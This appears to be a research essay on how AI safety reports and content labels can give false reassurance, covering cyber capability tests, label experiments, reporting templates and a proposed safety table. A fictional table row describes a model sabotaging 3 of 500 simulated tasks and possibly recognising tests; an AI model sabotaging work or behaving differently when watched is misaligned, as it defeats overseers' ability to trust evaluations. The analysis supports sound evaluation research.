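Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". An organization that read about Sol's failures and decided its own network was safe from AI attackers would have had to reconsider one model later. The finding about Sol was still true, but it was no longer a useful guide to what attackers might have.

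AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, that the network had no active defenders, and that a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with these models. AISI still considers the results to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

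A count of successes can also hide how close a model came. In the April tests, Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack on the weaker network, but it got through 16 of the 32 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22. Someone who saw only the success rates would have thought Opus 4.6 had no ability to carry out the attack. And if a model fails ten attempts out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, which is high enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

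The choice of test also matters. The security company Irregular gave Sol and GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware, at four levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 14% for Sol and 63% for Astra on the easy challenges, and 17% and 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, "Elite". A developer who set the threshold at that level could have reported both models as below it, and readers would have had no hint of the jump that AISI found.

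AISI's measurements of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own give a rough idea of how quickly such findings become outdated. AISI measures a task's difficulty by its length, meaning the time a human expert would need to complete it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and later models have improved faster than either estimate implied.

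If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a new model that handles tasks half as long as the threshold requires would have successors at the threshold in less than five months. Anthropic's August report covers its models as of July 15, and METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on November 5. Nobody has shown that ability in automated research grows as fast as in cyberattacks, but if it did, the best models would have improved by a factor of about 1.7 between those dates. Stelling and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

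### Gaps in evidence and mistaken beliefs

These cases show that a reassuring statement can rest on less evidence than it seems to. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, Anthropic's methods might have missed a higher risk, and Sol's failures didn't predict Astra's results. The cases don't show how much false reassurance the statements caused, because that depends on what readers believed. Someone who assumed that OpenAI tested only for catastrophes, or that any cyber result would soon be out of date, wouldn't have been misled.

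In the sycophancy case, most GPT-4o users had probably never read a safety document about the model. They may have trusted it because it was popular or because it was so agreeable. A missing test result can't have influenced people who didn't know there were tests. The METR reviewers read the documents closely, but they were looking for gaps and had a private version to help them, so their doubts are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would conclude.

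De Zoete's surprise at the Zero Energy results comes closest here to evidence of a mistaken belief. But it reflected an expert's forecast about future models, and it doesn't show that anyone read too much into a model's failure or a risk that a report left out. The experiment suggested earlier for model cards could test for this if participants read a real capability report instead.

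## Ways to state partial coverage, and what has been tested

Platforms and developers can seldom check everything, but they can make it clearer what they haven't checked. Researchers have measured how two remedies, verification labels and general warnings, change people's views of unlabeled items. The only evidence on "not checked" marks comes from marks that show where a picture came from. Nobody seems to have compared people who saw a stated coverage rate, or a note that unlabeled pictures may still be fake, with people who didn't. Researchers have proposed several templates for developers' safety documents and measured how well existing documents meet them, but haven't measured whether the templates prevent false reassurance.

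### Verification labels and general warnings

Verification labels have the best support, since they remove the effect in theory and slightly reversed it in the second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues. But somebody has to check each item first.

A general warning is much cheaper, because a platform can show one message at the top of the feed. Clayton and colleagues tested a message modeled on the tips for spotting false news that Facebook showed its users in 2017. Some participants read it before they saw any headlines, and others read harmless instructions laid out in the same way. Adding up the estimates in their regression gives the effect of the message with and without warnings on individual headlines, on a four-point scale of belief:

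| What the message was added to | False headlines without a warning | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| A feed with no warnings on headlines | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| A feed with some headlines marked "Disputed" | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| A feed with some headlines marked "Rated false" | −0.05 | +0.02 |

On its own, the message was a poor remedy because it lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Belief fell by 0.12 for true headlines and 0.08 for false ones, a difference that could be chance. Clayton and colleagues suggest that the message may have reminded people of misleading news in general. They also cite research showing that eyewitnesses reject some accurate details after a warning about misinformation.

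The implied truth effect can only occur when some headlines carry warnings, so the last two rows matter more. In those feeds, the general warning hardly changed belief in unlabeled headlines, perhaps because people assumed it referred to the headlines with warnings. The estimates are rough, and only the change for true headlines in the "Rated false" feed differs reliably from the result in a feed without warnings. Still, they give little reason to expect a general warning to cancel the implied truth effect, or to do much harm where specific warnings already exist.

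### A mark for "not checked"

An item can fail a check, pass it or never get one. If a platform labels any two of these outcomes, readers can infer the third when they see no label. Warnings and "not checked" labels would therefore give readers the same information as warnings and verification labels. The two schemes would look very different, though. If fact-checkers reach 5% of stories, the first scheme would put a "not checked" label on the other 95%, which the second would leave unlabeled.

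Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of such a mark, in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They asked 595 people in the United States and Britain to rate posts in a mock Twitter feed, then to rate the same posts again with an icon on each that opened a record of the picture's origin and edits. About half saw only normal records. The rest saw some marked "Incomplete" or "Invalid", with the icon in a different color.

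One post with an incomplete record was an honest news article. People who saw that record lowered their trust in the article by 0.48 points more, on a five-point scale, than people who saw a normal record for it. That difference is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, larger than the 0.09 by which AI labels lowered ratings of labeled pictures in the German Instagram experiment. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture.

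This result comes from a single honest post, and "incomplete" may sound worse than "not checked" because it suggests that something has gone missing. Still, the result suggests that readers can take a neutral statement about coverage as a warning. A "not checked" mark might then keep readers from wrongly trusting some fakes but make them wrongly doubt most true stories. If nearly every post had the mark, people might also stop noticing it.

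People trusted posts with normal records 0.08 points more when other posts in the feed had incomplete or invalid records. That is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the size of the implied authenticity effect in the German experiment. This isn't quite the same effect, because the posts with normal records carried a mark of their own.

### Whether unmarked photographs lose credibility

IPTC's working group hopes that people will come to distrust pictures without a signed record, but they would then distrust many genuine photographs too. The first consumer camera to write C2PA records, a Leica, came out only in 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and pictures that start out with a record often lose it. That book-length survey describes a C2PA record as evidence when present and "silent when absent".

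In the largest experiment on these marks, people found photographs more credible when they had one. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed 6,114 adults in Norway, Britain and the United States previews of news articles, all with authentic pictures. Compared with having no mark, a small logo raised a picture's credibility rating by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. A mark with details such as the source and date raised it by 0.54, and one that also described how the outlet had verified and edited the picture raised it by 0.77.

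The published comparison doesn't show whether marks raise ratings of marked pictures, lower ratings of unmarked ones, or both. Each participant rated two sets of three previews, usually with different kinds of mark, so some people rated unmarked pictures after seeing marked ones. If marks make people distrust pictures without them, these people should have rated the unmarked pictures lower than people who saw unmarked pictures first. Trattner and colleagues found that the order of the previews didn't affect ratings, which is some evidence against a large drop. They don't report how these two groups compare, but they have shared their data, so somebody could check without running a new experiment.

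Small marks may do neither good nor harm if people overlook them. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed some readers a photograph credited to the news agency and others the same photograph without the credit. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little across the versions of the article, and readers were poor at recalling where the picture had come from. The clearest sign of harm is still that people shared unlabeled true headlines less when other headlines had "TRUE" labels.

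These marks also have a property gap. A record of who took a picture and when is little evidence that the picture is fair, but the credibility score in the large experiment combined ratings of how fair, accurate and unbiased the pictures were. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) warns that C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what it can do.

A better label could make unlabeled pictures more misleading. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) tested ten AI label designs on 911 people. The most trusted design was a detailed label in the style of Content Credentials, though only 62 people saw it. People who trusted a label more also tended to trust the platform more, so they might expect it to catch more fakes. The experiment couldn't test this, because each group saw its label on all eight pictures, including four real ones.

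### The browser padlock

Since the 1990s, web browsers have shown a padlock when a connection is encrypted, which stops outsiders from reading or changing what passes between a person and a website, but the site itself may still belong to a criminal. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood what the padlock meant, and people often took it as a sign that a site was trustworthy. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used encrypted connections and so had a padlock too.

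The 11% are the people who knew the padlock's precise meaning, but the other 89% wouldn't necessarily trust any site that has one. Still, the figure shows that a mark can be familiar for more than twenty years without most people learning what it means. So people may not come to understand AI labels or Content Credentials just by seeing them often.

Google responded by marking the exceptions. Since July 2018, its Chrome browser has warned that pages without encryption are "Not secure". In September 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon. Encryption had become normal by then. Google reported that only 14% of the million most popular sites supported encryption in 2013, but by 2023 it protected more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows.

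Warnings alone work better for browsers than for news or AI pictures because a browser can check every connection itself. When Chrome shows no warning, the connection has passed that check, whereas an unlabeled picture on a platform that labels a third of its deepfakes may still be a deepfake. Chrome users could still take the lack of a warning as a sign that the site is honest, and Google's figures don't show whether removing the padlock made that mistake less common.

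### Coverage rates and notes about missing labels

In theory, stating the coverage rate should work well, because readers don't know it. Suppose a reader initially thinks that a picture is equally likely to be real or fake, and that the platform never labels a real picture as fake. If the reader assumes that the platform labels 75% of fakes, an unlabeled picture should seem 80% likely to be real. Learning that the true rate is 33% should lower that estimate to 60%.

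The second headline experiment can't show whether such a number helps, because everyone in it read the same rate, 75%. Another experiment could give some people a rate of 75%, others 5%, and others no rate. If all three groups trusted unlabeled headlines equally, publishing the rate would do little good.

Platforms also don't know their own rate, since they can't count the fakes they missed. They could estimate it by having experts examine a random sample of posts, but the sample would have to be much larger than the 400 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined. To estimate a rate of about 33% to within five percentage points, a platform would need about 340 deepfakes, or a little over 3,000 posts if deepfakes were as common as in that study. A large company could afford this, but would have to repeat it often, since labeling can change within months, as Instagram's did.

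A note that "no label does not mean authentic" is simpler because it stays true whatever the rate, but there is reason to doubt that people would take it in. In the headline experiment, more than a third of those who saw only warnings answered that fact-checkers had verified the unlabeled headlines, even though they had been given a similar explanation. The note would also have to correct a second mistake, since Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people used AI labels to judge whether claims were true. A reader who understood that an unlabeled picture might be AI-made could still be wrong about what a real photograph proves. If the note worked like the general warning, it could also make people doubt genuine photographs, which many already do.

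### What the reporting templates require

The three main templates for reporting AI tests would all make developers' documents more informative, but none requires a list of untested risks.

STREAM is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological weapons benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks). Developers who follow it explain which threat a test concerns and what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. They also give a sample question, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the uncertainty in the scores, and how human experts did, and they describe what evidence would show that their conclusion is wrong.

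*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the checklist with reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which include the sample question and the evidence that would overturn the conclusion. The reporting on any individual test met fewer criteria. The best-reported test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. The reports came out before the checklist. They were among the most detailed of their time, so most others would probably have scored lower.

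Two examples show how much a missing detail can matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how dangerous it might be. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology, so someone who read only that report could have concluded that o3 was no better at this than o1. On a harder version of the same test, published later, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

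STREAM applies to each test that a developer reports. A developer could therefore meet every criterion for its biology tests without mentioning that it had never tested for manipulation.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, want evaluators running any kind of test to report who they are, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card's section on what they tested includes when they will repeat the test and which model changes would make the result obsolete.

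Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing reports by developers and outside evaluators from 0 to 2 on each of these nine points. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what they tested (1.25), and lowest on access (0.35) and on who chose and paid the evaluators (0.15). Eighteen of the 20 mentioned limitations, but only eight did so thoroughly. An evaluator who reported that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would have received full marks for that item. This is a better incentive than scoring schemes for model cards provide, since they give little or no credit for admitting a gap.

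Audit Cards come closest to requiring a list of what nobody tested, since evaluators have to describe the scope of their work and the limits of their conclusions. But there is no fixed list of risk domains to compare that scope with. An evaluator who tested only for cyberattacks could describe those tests and their limits perfectly, and readers would still have to realize on their own that the evaluator hadn't tested for manipulation.

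Evaluation Cards are different because software fills them in from already published results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, applied the software to more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the framework calls for. Most model-benchmark pairs (98.2%) had results from only one organization each, so readers usually couldn't compare a score with another organization's.

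The software flags details missing from a result, but evaluators may leave fields blank. Reuel and colleagues allow this because few people filled in earlier forms that required a lot of work. If nobody has published a manipulation test for a model, there is no result to check, so the software doesn't flag the gap. It does sort benchmarks into 18 categories, so it could probably be extended to list the categories in which a model has no results.

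*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious approach that would make the scope of testing depend less on the developer. Independent auditors would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Each audit report would state its scope and one of four levels of assurance, depending on how much the auditors had to rely on the company's word. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. The report would also state the conditions its conclusions depend on, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions no longer held.

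### A safety table that includes the gaps

Suppose a fictional developer summarizes its safety tests like this:

| Risk domain | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Below threshold |
| Biological weapons | Below threshold |
| Child safety | Safe replies in 98% of tests |

The table could be entirely accurate and still give a poor picture of what the developer knows. Here is a fuller version for the same model:

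| Risk domain | Tested? | By whom | When | Result | What the result rules out | Reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Developer | January | Failed all 10 attempts to break into a simulated company network | A success rate above about 26% on that network | Harder networks cost too much to build |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Developer and a government institute | January | Below human experts on two tests, level with them on a third | Expert-level skill on the first two tests only | Questions withheld for security; the institute has confirmed the scores |
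| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | – | – | – | Nothing | No staff with clearance to see the material |
| Manipulation | No | – | – | – | Nothing | Developer knows of no reliable test |
| Loss of control | Yes | Developer | February | Sabotage in 3 of 500 simulated tasks | A rate above about 2% in similar tasks, if the model didn't recognize the tests | No tasks longer than a day |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Developer | February | Withheld | Nothing a reader can check | Could help competitors; an outside auditor has read it |
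| Child safety | Yes | A children's charity | November, on an earlier version | Unsafe replies in 20 of 1,000 conversations | A rate above about 3% in English, for that version | No reviewers for other languages |

Readers can't tell from the short table that the developer left out a bad result on sabotage, withheld another result and never tested two domains. The fuller table separates these cases. Its column on what each result rules out addresses the property gap. A school can see that the child safety result applies only to English and to an earlier version of the model, and a bank can see that the cyberattack result still allows for a lot of danger.

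Somebody other than the developer should choose the rows, because the developer could leave out the awkward ones. A regulator could start with the risks in the EU code and add some that matter to ordinary customers. The list would have to be short, since few people would read a table with hundreds of rows. A last row for "all other risks" probably wouldn't help much, because the students who judged cars gave too little weight to "all other attributes".

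### Costs

The table would fit on one page, so it would add little to a developer's risk report, which can run to nearly 200 pages. Length is a bigger problem for anyone who summarizes the report. A journalist with room for one sentence will probably still write that the model is below the threshold for cyberattacks.

The table could also cause needless alarm. If people react to "not tested" as they did to an incomplete record, they may treat an untested domain as a failed one. A developer that published the full table might look worse than a competitor that had tested less and published only its passes. Honest developers would have a reason to go back to the short version, unless a regulator or large customers required the full table from everyone.

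The risk of helping attackers depends on the column. Attackers can test a model themselves, so a "No" beside nuclear weapons reveals little. Test questions and detailed results on biological weapons could reveal more. When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM, they accepted details that a developer had withheld for security if an outside party vouched for them. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a summary or a redacted report, while the board, the executives and in some cases regulators receive the full one. The table could accommodate both arrangements as long as it still includes a row for each withheld result.

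Finally, people may not read any of it. Readers who can't remember whether a photograph had a credit are unlikely to study seven columns. This is a reason to put "No" in the table, next to the results people came for, instead of in a limitations paragraph at the end. Even then, someone looking for the cyberattack result might read only that row.

### An experiment with three kinds of reader

Researchers could extend the model card experiment suggested earlier by testing the table on the public, journalists, and staff who buy software for companies or governments. Participants would read the figures from the earlier example of careful and careless developers and be told that this developer publishes every result, good or bad.

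Members of the public would read one of four documents about the same fictional model:

1. a plain description with no safety results
2. a short table with three passes
3. the short table and a sentence explaining that the developer tested for nothing else
4. the full table, with the same three passes and a row showing that nobody tested for manipulation

Participants would first rate how safe the model is overall and decide whether they would let a teenager use it. The researchers would then ask them how likely the model is to be safe from misuse for manipulation. The right answer is 70% for the plain description and 84% for each of the other three documents. If the average answer were 95% with the short table and 85% with the full one, the full table would have removed most of the false reassurance.

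The researchers should also ask about cyberattacks, which the model passed in all three tables. A good table would lower people's estimates for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. If both fell, the table would work like the general warning on news, which made people doubt true headlines as well as false ones.

With 400 people per document, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about five percentage points or more, assuming individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Buyers and journalists are harder to recruit. With 100 of them per document, the experiment could detect only differences of about ten points or more, so the researchers might give these groups only the short and full tables.

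Buyers would also choose between two products with the same three passes, one documented with the short table and the other with the full table. They could ask either seller for more information before deciding. If they mostly chose the product with the short table and asked nothing, developers would lose sales by publishing the full table, and few would do so voluntarily.

Journalists would have half an hour to write a short news story from one of the tables. The researchers would count how many stories mentioned an untested risk, then give the stories to new members of the public and ask them the same questions about manipulation and cyberattacks. Some journalists should get the full table inside a system card of realistic length, to see whether they find it before the deadline.
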